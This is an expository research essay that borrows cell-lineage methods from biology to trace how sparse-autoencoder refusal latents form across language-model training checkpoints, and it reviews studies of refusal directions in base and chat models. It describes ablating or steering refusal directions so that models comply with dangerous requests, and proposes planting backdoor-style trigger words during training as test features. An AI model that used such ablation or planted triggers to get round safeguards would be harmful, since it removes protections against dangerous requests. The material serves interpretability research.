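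In other respects, dictionaries are much easier to work with than cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so a biologist who measures a tissue on day 5 and day 10 measures different cells each time. Researchers can run the same texts through a saved checkpoint any number of times, and can add new texts years later. They can also fit several dictionaries with different seeds at every checkpoint, to separate the effect of the seed from that of training.

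### Tracing a refusal latent backwards

We could adapt these methods to find when a refusal latent emerges during training. The procedure would use mutual matching and the option to reject a match, both from label transfer, but not batch correction. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose a developer has released a chat model with its earlier checkpoints. A researcher fits a dictionary to the final checkpoint and finds a latent, R, that fires on dangerous requests. Removing R makes the model comply with many of them, so the researcher labels R a refusal latent. The researcher then assembles 4,000 new texts: 1,000 dangerous requests, 1,000 harmless requests with similar wording, and 2,000 ordinary passages. The texts have to be new because the researcher chose R for how it fires on the old ones.

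The researcher next measures how well R can be found when the model has not changed. She fits ten more dictionaries to the final checkpoint with different seeds and compares their latents' firing patterns with those of the original dictionary by co-activation. A latent counts as a match for R only if it is the most similar latent to R in its dictionary and R is the most similar latent to it in the original one. Nine of the ten dictionaries contain a match, with similarities from 0.78 to 0.91.

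The lowest of these nine values, 0.78, becomes the rejection threshold. If another true counterpart came from the same distribution, it would have about a one in ten chance of falling below the threshold and being rejected.

The researcher uses the hold-out test from cell biology to check that the threshold also rejects false matches, deleting the match from each of the nine dictionaries and searching again. The best remaining candidates, such as a latent for news reports about weapons, score at most 0.61. If they had scored 0.8, the texts would have been inadequate for distinguishing R from its neighbours.

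The researcher now fits ten dictionaries to each earlier checkpoint and applies the same rule. If none of ten fits contains a match, the true rate of finding one could still be as high as 26 percent, because

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

A control can narrow this down. Biologists sometimes add cells of a known type to every sample to check whether the measurement detects them. The researcher can similarly plant an artificial feature in the activations of an early checkpoint. On every token where R fires in the final model, the researcher adds a small vector in a fixed random direction, scaled to R's firing strength. The researcher then fits ten more dictionaries to the altered activations to estimate how often a dictionary recovers a feature of that strength and rarity.

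A linear probe is a check that doesn't depend on dictionaries. Its accuracy in the table is the share of held-out requests it correctly classifies as dangerous or harmless, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Fits with a match for R | Fits that recover the planted feature | Probe accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chat model | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 98% | Found |
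| End of pretraining | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 94% | Found |
| Step 50,000 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 86% | Found in some fits |
| Step 10,000 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73% | Not found |
| Step 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 51% | Absent at the planted strength |
| Step 0 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% | Not found |

The evidence justifies calling R "absent" only at step 1,000. Dictionaries at that step can recover a feature of this kind, but none of them contains R, and the probe performs at chance. The recovery rate of eight in ten is a rough estimate, but even if the true rate were 50 percent, all ten fits would miss the feature only 0.1 percent of the time. The estimated rate may also be too high, since a random direction is probably easier to recover than a real feature surrounded by similar ones. A weaker version of R could still be present, so the researcher should repeat the test with shorter planted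 vectors.

At step 10,000, the dictionaries also contain no match, but the probe partly separates the requests. The activations therefore carry some of the relevant information, perhaps too weakly for a latent to capture or spread over several latents. The right entry is "not found". Step 0 should get the same entry because its dictionaries recover the planted feature in only one of ten fits. Although nobody expects a random network to recognise dangerous requests, dictionaries this unreliable can't show that it doesn't.

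The match at the end of pretraining shows only that a latent already fired on much the same texts before the model had any training in refusal. The label "refusal latent" rests partly on an ablation in the final model, and similar firing patterns don't show that the ablation would have the same effect earlier in training. The researcher would have to repeat it at each checkpoint.

The three matches at step 50,000 may mean that the feature was still changing and its similarity to R was close to the threshold. If a feature changes gradually, its similarity to its final form will fall below any threshold at early enough checkpoints. Matching in stages can trace the feature further back by using the latents at step 50,000 as the reference for step 10,000.

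In *Zebrafish optic nerve injury results in systemic retinal ganglion cell dedifferentiation*, researchers transferred cell labels in two steps because some of their samples differed too much from the published reference, which had 32 subtypes of a nerve cell in the eye. They labeled cells from uninjured fish first, then used those cells to label the remaining samples. They did not find the rarest subtype, combined three others they could not separate, and named two new ones. A record of a chain of latents would need a separate entry for each of these outcomes.

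Mutual matching can still miss a split. If two latents shared R's role equally at step 10,000, both would fail the threshold. Before recording "not found", the researcher should check R's row in a transport plan, or compare R's firing pattern with the sum of its two or three closest candidates.

The example needs 121 fits, including the one for the original dictionary and those with planted features. At the speed Inaba and colleagues reported, these would take about 180 hours on one graphics processor for a single layer.

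## Trajectory inference in single-cell biology, and its use for features

Label transfer can recognise a refusal latent at an earlier checkpoint only while the latent still resembles its final form. If the latent grew out of something different, such as a latent for violent vocabulary, label transfer will miss that earlier latent. Developmental biologists ask the same question about cells, such as which cells of a five-day embryo gave rise to the heart cells of a ten-day one. Sequencing destroys cells, so samples taken on the two days have none in common. *Cell trajectory inference based on schrödinger problem and a mechanistic model* (2026) still describes the paths of individual cells as inaccessible, even though repeated sampling shows how the whole population changes. Trajectory inference is the attempt to reconstruct those paths from the samples.

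### Pseudotime

Many methods need only one sample. In adult bone marrow, for instance, blood cells at every stage of maturity exist side by side. A typical method links each cell to the cells with the most similar gene activity, takes a cell known to be immature as the root, and measures how far every other cell lies from the root along the links. That distance is the cell's pseudotime, which gives the cells an order but has no unit such as hours.

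Trajectory inference methods can find an order where none exists. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* (2025) simulated four groups of cells with no path between them. Slingshot, a widely used method, still inferred a trajectory through them, and a second program then identified genes that seemed to change along it. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, a 2026 review, warns that trajectories inferred from snapshots do not establish which cells descended from which.

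One could make the same mistake with the dictionary of a finished language model. Its latents range from single words to broad concepts, and a pseudotime method could order them from simple to abstract. That order might even resemble the one that Inaba and colleagues saw across checkpoints, but it would not be evidence that a particular concept latent had developed from a particular word latent.

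A rise along pseudotime also does not show what a feature does. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied sparse autoencoder latents in Geneformer, a neural network trained on gene activity. Fourteen of the latents fired more strongly in mature immune cells than in immature ones. When Kendiukhov amplified them in immature cells, the three from the latest layer tested always pushed the network's output towards maturity, but those from two of the earlier layers mostly pushed it away. The shifts were tiny. Likewise, a latent that fires increasingly on dangerous requests during training could work against refusal.

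Checkpoints come with known step numbers, so methods designed for time courses are a better model for tracing features. *Optimal-transport analysis of single-cell gene expression sheds light on reprogramming* (Schiebinger, Shu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 existing methods and found that 33 could not handle time-course data, 25 ignored the sampling times, and the other four ignored growth. On the paper's own data, Monocle2, a program that ignores sampling times, inferred that day 0 cells turned into day 18 cells, which then turned into day 8 cells.

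### Waddington-OT, step by step

Schiebinger and colleagues introduced Waddington-OT, named after the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured developing cells as marbles rolling through a landscape of branching valleys. OT stands for optimal transport, the mathematics that Suvorikova and colleagues later used to compare dictionaries. The main dataset records mouse connective-tissue cells as four added genes turn some of them into stem cells. It contains 259,155 cells from 39 time points over 18 days, mostly 12 hours apart.

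The method assumes that cells change little between neighbouring time points. For each pair of neighbouring time points, it reduces the gene activity of both samples to principal components. The cost $c(x,y)$ of turning early cell $x$ into late cell $y$ is the squared distance between them in this reduced space, divided by the median squared distance for that pair so that the same settings work for every pair.

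Next comes growth. Suppose that 90 of 100 early cells are of a type that neither divides nor dies, and the other 10 are stem cells that divide twice before the next sample. There are then 90 of the first type and 40 stem cells, so the stem cells' share has risen from 10 to about 31 percent. A plan that has to conserve shares would turn 23 percent of the first type into stem cells, although no cell changed type. Methods that ignored growth made this error on the real data, where they derived many stem cells from dying cells of another type. Waddington-OT therefore multiplies each early cell's weight by its expected number of descendants. If $p(x)$ is the original weight, $g(x)$ the growth per unit of time and $\Delta t$ the interval, the new weight is

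$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,g(x)^{\Delta t}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,g(x')^{\Delta t}}.$$

Researchers can estimate $g$ from genes involved in division and death, or start with equal growth for all cells, as *Direct specification of lymphatic endothelium from mesenchymal progenitors* (2025) did for lack of better information.

These estimates may be wrong, and chance in sampling can look like growth. If a cell type makes up 5 percent of the population throughout, but 4 percent of the first sample and 6 percent of the second, it seems to have grown by half. The method therefore relaxes the marginal constraints, as unbalanced transport allows. The plan $\pi$ minimises

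$$\sum_{x,y} c(x,y)\,\pi(x,y) + \varepsilon \sum_{x,y} \pi(x,y)\log \pi(x,y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{row sums} \,\|\, q) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{column sums} \,\|\, p'),$$

where $p'$ holds the weights of the late cells. Each KL term is zero when the sums equal the weights and grows as they move apart. The default settings are $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 50$. An early cell can thus have more or fewer descendants than expected, at a modest penalty, but every late cell must receive almost exactly its full weight from early ones. The program takes the row sums of the solution as improved growth estimates and solves the problem again, several times over.

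Finally, the method chains the plans by matrix multiplication. Starting from the stem cells at day 18, it finds a weighted set of likely parents at day 17.5, then the parents of those at day 17, and so on. Running the plans forward gives descendants. Schiebinger and colleagues advise against computing one direct plan between distant times, which would not generally equal the chain. The results can show groups of cells separating gradually. The ancestors of two major groups differed by 30 percent at day 3 and 60 percent at day 6. The share of all cells on the path to stem cells fell from about 40 percent at day 8.5 to 10 percent at day 10 in one growth medium and 1 percent at day 11 in the other.

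Schiebinger and colleagues checked the plans by leaving out a time point, predicting its population from the samples before and after, and comparing the prediction with the measured cells. The prediction was about as close to the real sample as two batches from that time point were to each other. A researcher could do the same with checkpoints by predicting the firing patterns at step 20,000 from those at steps 10,000 and 30,000, with a second seed in place of the second batch. But the test compares populations, so a method can pass it and still assign particular cells to the wrong parents.

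### What moscot adds

A plan between two samples has one entry for every pair of cells. Stecher and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 65,536 latents to Pythia-410M, and a plan between two dictionaries of that size would have 4.3 billion entries, or about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Klein, Palla and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping cells through time and space with moscot*, rebuilt the method to handle such sizes. In their test, Waddington-OT ran out of memory above 75,000 cells per time point, whereas moscot linked two time points with 275,000 cells each. Moscot computes costs as it needs them instead of storing the whole table, and can also restrict the plan to a simpler, low-rank form whose memory use grows linearly with the number of cells. Klein and colleagues used it to trace 1.7 million mouse cells across 20 time points.

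On broad measures of accuracy, moscot did about as well as TOME, a nearest-neighbour method designed for that dataset. The two differed more on growth. For one pair of time points, a single-cell extension of TOME implied that over 19 percent of the embryo's cells were dying, when the real figure at that stage is typically below 10 percent. Klein and colleagues could tune moscot to realistic rates. This helps only if realistic rates are known, and nobody has an independent estimate of how often features appear or disappear.

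Moscot can also combine several kinds of measurement on one cell, which for latents might mean firing patterns and the effects of ablation. Another option, Gromov–Wasserstein transport, compares sets of points in different spaces by searching for a plan that preserves the distances within each set. This suits decoder directions because, if training only rotated the activation space between two checkpoints, the angles among a dictionary's directions would stay the same, and the method could match them without knowing the rotation. However, stretching the space would change the angles, and refitting the dictionary changes them too.

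Merging similar latents before matching could save computation, but it could also hide a rare refusal latent. Klein and colleagues tried this with cells, merging similar ones into "metacells" before matching. The broad results hardly changed, but the method no longer resolved the rare cells that later form eggs and sperm.

### Different histories, same snapshots

More cells and faster programs do not remove a deeper problem. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from a balance equation. Let $p(x,t)$ be the density of cells in state $x$ at time $t$, $v(x)$ their average velocity through the space of states, and $R(x)$ the rate at which cells enter or leave the population there. Then

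$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(p\,v) + R\,p.$$

The number of cells in a small region of gene-expression space changes because cells move in or out, or because they divide, die, or enter or leave the tissue. Repeated samples give estimates of the cell density $p$ and its rate of change, but not of the velocity $v$ or the net rate of cell gain $R$. These two can compensate for each other, so a state may become more common because cells moved into it or because new ones arose there. For dictionaries, the latents alone likewise cannot show whether a feature developed from an earlier one or appeared independently.

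Even if $R$ were known, several histories would remain possible. The velocity is an average, so a slow drift could mean that all the cells are moving one way, or that many are moving in opposite directions with slightly more going one way than the other. Circular motion can't be detected, because it can continue without changing the density anywhere. Similarly, if two latents exchanged roles between checkpoints, the later dictionary would contain the same two firing patterns, and transport would show no movement.

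Cells also have properties that RNA counts do not measure, such as how tightly their DNA is packed, and these can lead two apparently identical cells to different fates. A latent's firing pattern is similarly incomplete, because two latents can fire on the same dangerous requests while only one causes refusals. Training may then preserve only that one.

Weinreb and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that the measured state contains everything relevant to the future, that there is no circular motion, and that the rates at which cells enter and exit are known. On simulated cells that choose between two fates, their method's estimates of fate and order both correlated with the truth at more than 0.96 when the method was given the right rates. With fivefold errors in its settings, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for order but could drop to about 0.77 for fate. When the simulated genes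 oscillated before the cells chose a fate, the method could not predict the choice at all for cells still oscillating.

Such assumptions can work well in practice. On real mouse blood cells, the same method's predictions correlated at 0.91 with fates measured in earlier experiments, after Weinreb and colleagues excluded one population whose potential was disputed. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant et al., 2021) proved that limited samples are enough to recover the true trajectories for one class of random processes. No one has yet shown that a language model's features during training belong to such a class.

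### Barcodes that record descent

*A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods* (2019) tested 45 methods on 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets and concluded that the choice of method should depend mainly on the size of the dataset and the shape of the trajectory. A method that assumes a tree will fit a tree well, but it cannot represent two branches merging, as latents may do. Shape is a poor basis for choosing a method in advance for a checkpoint study, because the study is meant to discover the shape of a feature's history.

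Comparing one inference with another also does not establish that either is correct. *Gateway analysis reveals transient molecular programs at cell-fate transitions* (2026) uses the fates inferred by Waddington-OT to benchmark a new method, but both methods draw on the same cells, so they could share an error.

Biologists can improve on trajectory inference by marking cells with DNA barcodes, short sequences that a cell passes on to all its descendants. In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (2020), Weinreb and others barcoded blood progenitors from mice, let them divide, and sequenced some members of each family early and others after they had matured. They could then compare the early cells' RNA with what their sisters had become. Sister cells shared biases towards particular fates, and RNA sequencing did not detect these biases, which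 is direct evidence for hidden properties. Cells also committed to a fate earlier than the best inference methods indicated. If the same is true of features, the training step at which an inferred lineage branches is better read as the latest time the split could have happened than as the exact time.

Barcodes can also improve the inference itself. Forrow and Schiebinger (2021), in *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, first use the family tree of the late cells to move close relatives towards each other, which gives a rough estimate of their ancestors' states. They then match these estimates to the early cells by optimal transport. In simulations, the barcodes made little difference when one group of cells split into two. They helped greatly when two groups with different origins became alike, because a method that uses only the cells' present state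 assigns similar cells to similar ancestors.

Biologists know the entire cell family tree of the worm *C. elegans*, which allowed a test on real data. On 5,123 cells whose place in the tree was fully known, LineageOT made smaller errors than Waddington-OT for most cells. In another simulation, which is relevant to widely spaced checkpoints, the gap between samples was too long. Two late groups of cells ended up closer to cells that were not their ancestors than to their true ancestors, and transport alone matched them wrongly.

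CoSpar, another method for barcoded cells, assumes that each state leads to few others and that similar cells have similar fates. But the barcode data it uses can be biased. *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference* (2024) found a sampling bias in barcodes read at several times. Families that divide quickly have more members and are more likely to appear in more than one sample, so the families available for testing are not typical. Recording methods have meanwhile become far more complete. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* (2026) reconstructed the family trees of 16 mouse embryos with more than 1.5 million cells in total, resolving about 75 percent of all cell divisions in the period it covered.

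### Every cell has a parent, but a feature may not

When Waddington-OT is applied to latents instead of cells, the meaning of growth depends on how the latents are weighted. If every latent counts equally, as every cell does, a latent that splits in two has grown by a factor of two. If latents are weighted by energy, a clean split leaves the total unchanged, and growth means that the feature became stronger.

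When a latent's energy share doubles from 1 to 2 percent, balanced transport lets the earlier latent supply only half of the later share. Relaxing the row constraints solves this problem. With the default settings of Waddington-OT, the earlier latent supplies about 99 percent of the later share.

The nearly fixed columns are a more serious matter. They are right for cells, since every cell comes from another cell, but they still force an ancestor on a new feature, as balanced transport does. The following invented example has three checkpoints:

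- At step 10,000, one latent fires on software licences and holds 20 percent of the dictionary's energy.
- By step 20,000, the model has dropped that feature. An unrelated latent for dangerous requests has appeared, also with 20 percent.
- By step 30,000, the new latent has split into one for weapons, with 70 percent of its energy, and one for drugs, with 30 percent.

The remaining 80 percent belongs to a latent that never changes. The cost is $2(1-\rho)$, as for Suvorikova and colleagues, where $\rho$ is the co-activation of two latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, the costs are not divided by their median and $\varepsilon$ is close to 0. For two latents of equal energy that have no better partners, the fraction that the plan moves is then

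$$e^{-c/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}.$$

The licence latent and the latent for dangerous requests never fire together, so $c = 2$. With that value, the default settings move a fraction $e^{-2/51}$, or 96 percent. The table shows how much of each later latent's energy the plan traces to the named latent.

| Setting | Dangerous requests traced to licences (truth: 0%) | Weapons traced to dangerous requests (truth: 100%) | Drugs traced to dangerous requests (truth: 100%) |
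|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced transport | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Default, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 50$ | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | 37% | 91% | 51% |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 14% | 81% | 25% |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.25$ | 2% | 61% | 6% |

Chaining the balanced plan over both intervals traces the drugs latent entirely to the software licence latent. Lower penalties weaken this false link, but they also weaken the true ones. At a penalty of 0.25, the link to the licence latent has almost disappeared, and so has the true link between the dangerous-requests latent and the drugs latent. Rescaling each latent's ancestry to add up to 100 percent would make the result worse, because the licence latent is the only available ancestor and would again be assigned all of the ancestry.

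The gradual loss comes from the KL penalty. Schiebinger and colleagues mention total variation as an alternative, which charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for each unit of energy left without a partner on either side. Moving a unit then pays only if $2(1-\rho) < 2\lambda$, which means

$$\rho > 1 - \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the plan keeps every link with a co-activation above 0.5 and cuts the rest. This classifies every link in the example correctly, since the true links have co-activations of 0.84 and 0.55 and the false one has 0. The rule is again a threshold, but unlike one-to-one matching, it lets a latent have several descendants. A part that took less than a quarter of the original's energy would still count as new.

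In real dictionaries, refitting lowers the co-activation of true counterparts, while frequently active latents can have co-activation well above 0 even when they are unrelated. A researcher should therefore choose $\lambda$ by comparing dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint with different seeds, where every birth and death is false, and then check that this $\lambda$ still detects real births and deaths in known cases.

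### Planting features at a known step

Features with known origins would be the equivalent of barcodes. The simplest case is a feature that could not have existed before a certain training step because the researcher first added the relevant data at that step. A backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, is one example.

Pythia suits such a test because its checkpoints and data order are public. A researcher could resume training two copies from step 10,000, one on the original data and one on the same data with additions, such as a few dozen made-up words, each followed by its own fixed phrase. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 would occur about 210 times per step. Some words would first appear at step 10,000 and others later. Some would stop appearing after a while, to create features that should fade. The model might retain these words long afterwards, so a probe or an ablation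 would have to confirm that each feature had disappeared.

Two more kinds of addition would test for the errors in the licence example. The researcher could create a split by giving a word one continuation at first and later two, depending on the topic of the text. They could create a replacement by stopping one word just as an unrelated word starts, at the same frequency. A lineage method should report two descendants for the split, and a death and a birth for the replacement. Its score would include how far its dates are from the true ones and how many replacements it mistakes for continuity. Anything it finds for these words in the unmodified copy is a false detection.

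Good results would be easier to get here than for refusal, because a made-up word is a sharp and consistent signal, while dangerous requests take many forms. The bias that affects barcoded cells would also apply. Dictionaries recover frequent and strong features more reliably, so these would make up most of the successful cases. The planted words should therefore cover a wide range of frequencies, down to that of dangerous requests in ordinary text, and results should be reported separately for each frequency.

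A test without the language model would take less compute. *SynthSAEBench* builds artificial activations from known features, and a researcher could generate a series of such datasets in which features appear, rotate, split and vanish on a schedule. The researcher would then know every lineage, including those of features that merge. The test would measure the errors of the dictionary and the matching, but not whether real training changes features in the ways the schedule assumes.

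Neither test shows what an existing refusal latent developed from. A planted word marks only its own feature, whereas a DNA barcode passes to all of a cell's descendants, whatever they become. A warm start comes closer to inheritance, but a latent can keep its number after it stops representing the same feature. "Descended from" also needs to be defined for latents in terms of some fact about training, whereas a cell has a parent whether or not anyone recorded the division. Similar firing patterns at neighbouring checkpoints are only indirect evidence of that fact.

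That fact could be dependence, which an experiment can test. Suppose transport suggests that a refusal latent grew out of an earlier latent for violent vocabulary. The researcher resumes training from the earlier checkpoint, subtracts the earlier latent's direction from the activations at every step, and checks whether the refusal latent still forms on time. Because any such removal might slow learning, the researcher also does a control run that removes a different latent of similar energy instead. If the refusal latent is late only in the first run, its formation depended on the earlier latent. If it forms on time in both runs, either the inferred ancestry was wrong or the refusal latent can form without the earlier one.

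## Experiments on refusal before and after fine-tuning

Safety training after pretraining could create new refusal features, or it could make existing features fire on dangerous requests. If the features are new, their lineage begins near the end of training, and earlier checkpoints contain at most their components. If they already existed, their lineage may go back to a feature for something in ordinary web text that is unrelated to safety, such as apologies.

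### The refusal direction

Most of the evidence concerns directions and probes, because researchers have seldom matched refusal latents between models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, described refusal with one vector, the difference between a chat model's average activation on harmful instructions and its average on harmless ones:

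$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Strengthening or weakening this direction in the activations makes a model refuse more or less often.

The formula for $r$ works at any checkpoint, but it compares requests and doesn't use the model's answers. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including their vocabulary, the model's recognition of harm and its decision to decline. Even a base model, which has had only pretraining, yields such a vector if it never refuses anything.

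*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later results, both from 2025, that found more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when its refusal has been suppressed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal depends on cones, infinite families of directions, any of which can produce it.

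*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or unclear requests. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of refusal latents shared across categories, plus category-specific latents that shape the style of the refusal.

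These components may also emerge at different points in training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a special training method and identified refusal directions at several stages. In the final versions of three models, seven or eight of these directions were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A researcher who traces one refusal latent from a finished model may therefore learn how only one of several components developed.

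### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training, so the training does not create refusal from nothing. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models 90 percent. Kissane and colleagues report that both kinds of model refused only 3 percent of harmless requests.

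In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat models also seem to share a refusal mechanism. The chat model's refusal direction changed how often the base model refused, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

Both models came out after ChatGPT, however, so their pretraining text may contain refusals that ChatGPT wrote. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen 2 had deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its data predate ChatGPT. Its base model still refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. When steered with its own direction, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not help. Directions also transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and its chat version, Vicuna.

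A contributor to the discussion under the post reported a lower refusal rate for Pythia-12B, which refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A base model produces a plausible continuation of a text, and that can include an assistant declining a request. Refusal at a pretraining checkpoint therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so a study that uses behaviour to date when refusal emerges has to use the same prompt at every checkpoint.

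### What a base dictionary captures of a chat model

If fine-tuning only uses features the base model already has, a dictionary fitted to the base model should also describe the chat model. Kissane and colleagues tested this in separate work in 2024, summarised in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). They replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85 percent of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01 percent for the chat model's own dictionary. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, though, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

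Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they fitted a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents to 2 billion tokens of web text. The variance that the dictionary did not explain rose by about 5 percent when they replaced the web text with chat conversations, and by only another 2 to 3 percent when they also replaced the base model with the chat model. It hardly rose for the Qwen dictionaries, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

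These averages are weak evidence about refusal because a missing rare feature hardly changes them, and because a dictionary can approximate a new direction by adding up several old ones.

Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning causes feature drift, meaning that the same features remain available but fire in different contexts. To test this, they ran both models on identical text and kept the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. They measured the overlap between the sets of latents that fired, $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{chat}}$, as

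$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents active in the base and chat models ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents fire on each token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The reconstruction of the chat activation had 30 to 70 percent of the squared error that the base activation had as an approximation of it.

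Some of this follows from how the tokens were selected. They were chosen because the two activations differ, and a dictionary that reconstructs two different vectors well will usually need different latents for them. A useful comparison would be two tokens within the base model whose activations differ by the same amount.

### Sixty-four latents and the refusal direction

In a case study on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The top 64 latents in the two rankings had only 5 in common. For each set, they then found the combination of decoder directions, with non-negative weights, that best approximated the chat model's refusal direction.

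| Latents chosen from | Latents used | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 8 | 0.30 |
| Chat model | 16 | 0.37 |
| Chat model | 64 | 0.51 |
| Base model | 64 | 0.34 |

When Galichin and colleagues added the combined direction of 64 latents chosen from the chat model, that model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. With the latents chosen from the base model, the share stayed below 5 percent. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning repurposed existing latents for refusal.

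That reading is plausible, but a cosine of 0.51 means that the latents account for only $0.51^2 \approx 26$ percent of the direction's squared length. The rest could be new, or it could have been in the base model but missing from the dictionary. Kissane and others, whom Galichin and colleagues cite, found that base-model dictionaries fitted to chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions. A dictionary fitted to web text may therefore understate what the base model already had.

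The difference between the two sets of 64 may also come only from their angles to the refusal direction. Any vector with a cosine of 0.51 to that direction has a component along it of about half the vector's length. With 16 latents chosen from the chat model, the cosine is 0.37, close to the base set's 0.34. The paper reports successful control only with 32 latents or more. Testing random directions at the same angles would show whether the choice of latents matters.

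A third difficulty is that some latents may have changed because of the prompt format, which would affect the overlap of 5 in 64. The chat model read each instruction in its chat format, while the base model read it as plain text followed by a line break. Running both models on identical text would separate the effect of format from that of fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder on the same two models and found several refusal latents that seemed specific to the chat model, even after correcting for latents wrongly identified as chat-specific. This may be consistent with feature drift, because if an existing direction starts to fire on dangerous requests after fine-tuning, the crosscoder can represent the change with a latent that has a decoder direction only in the chat model. Comparing the refusal latents' decoder directions with the base model's dictionary would show whether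 the base model already used them for something else.

Feature drift also complicates the choice of similarity measure. Firing patterns are the safer basis for matching in early pretraining, but in fine-tuning most activations keep nearly the same direction, while the inputs a latent fires on may change. Matching by firing pattern would then count an existing latent recruited for refusal as a birth, while matching by decoder direction would count it as a survivor. Tracing a lineage from pretraining into fine-tuning therefore requires both measures.

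### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Tsatsos found that the recognition of harmful requests survives fine-tuning well. He trained linear probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

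The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82). The probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

It is less certain what the probes detect. On XSTest they beat a classifier that sees only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on the second set the lead was sometimes as small as 0.03, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly found that probes for malicious requests learn superficial patterns, even though the models could classify the requests accurately when asked. Probes that detect harmfulness at an early checkpoint may therefore be detecting only vocabulary.

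*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The other was Meta's finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Directions for true and false statements were nearly the same in all three models, but the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the other two. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests after Du and colleagues added a refusal direction from one of the models.

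| Source of the direction | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction added | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction has limited use in later models. The 8 percent result supports this, but the 85 percent result does not, at least for causing refusals. The SFT model is an early version of Tülu 3, which a different organisation from the Instruct model's developer trained from the same base model. Even so, the two models' directions work almost interchangeably. Both fine-tunings may have used the same part of the base model, or the similar wording of refusals may have pushed them towards the same solution.

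Tsatsos found a modest rotation in Llama-3.1-8B, while Du and colleagues found almost no similarity in the same model. This is surprising because both studies contrasted safe and unsafe requests. But Tsatsos measured activations over the end of the request, while Du and colleagues chose, for each model, the direction with the largest effect on refusal. If harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found, the two studies probably measured different things. Recognition of a harmful request would then come mostly from pretraining, and its link to refusal mostly from fine-tuning.

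### Dates from the Olmo checkpoints

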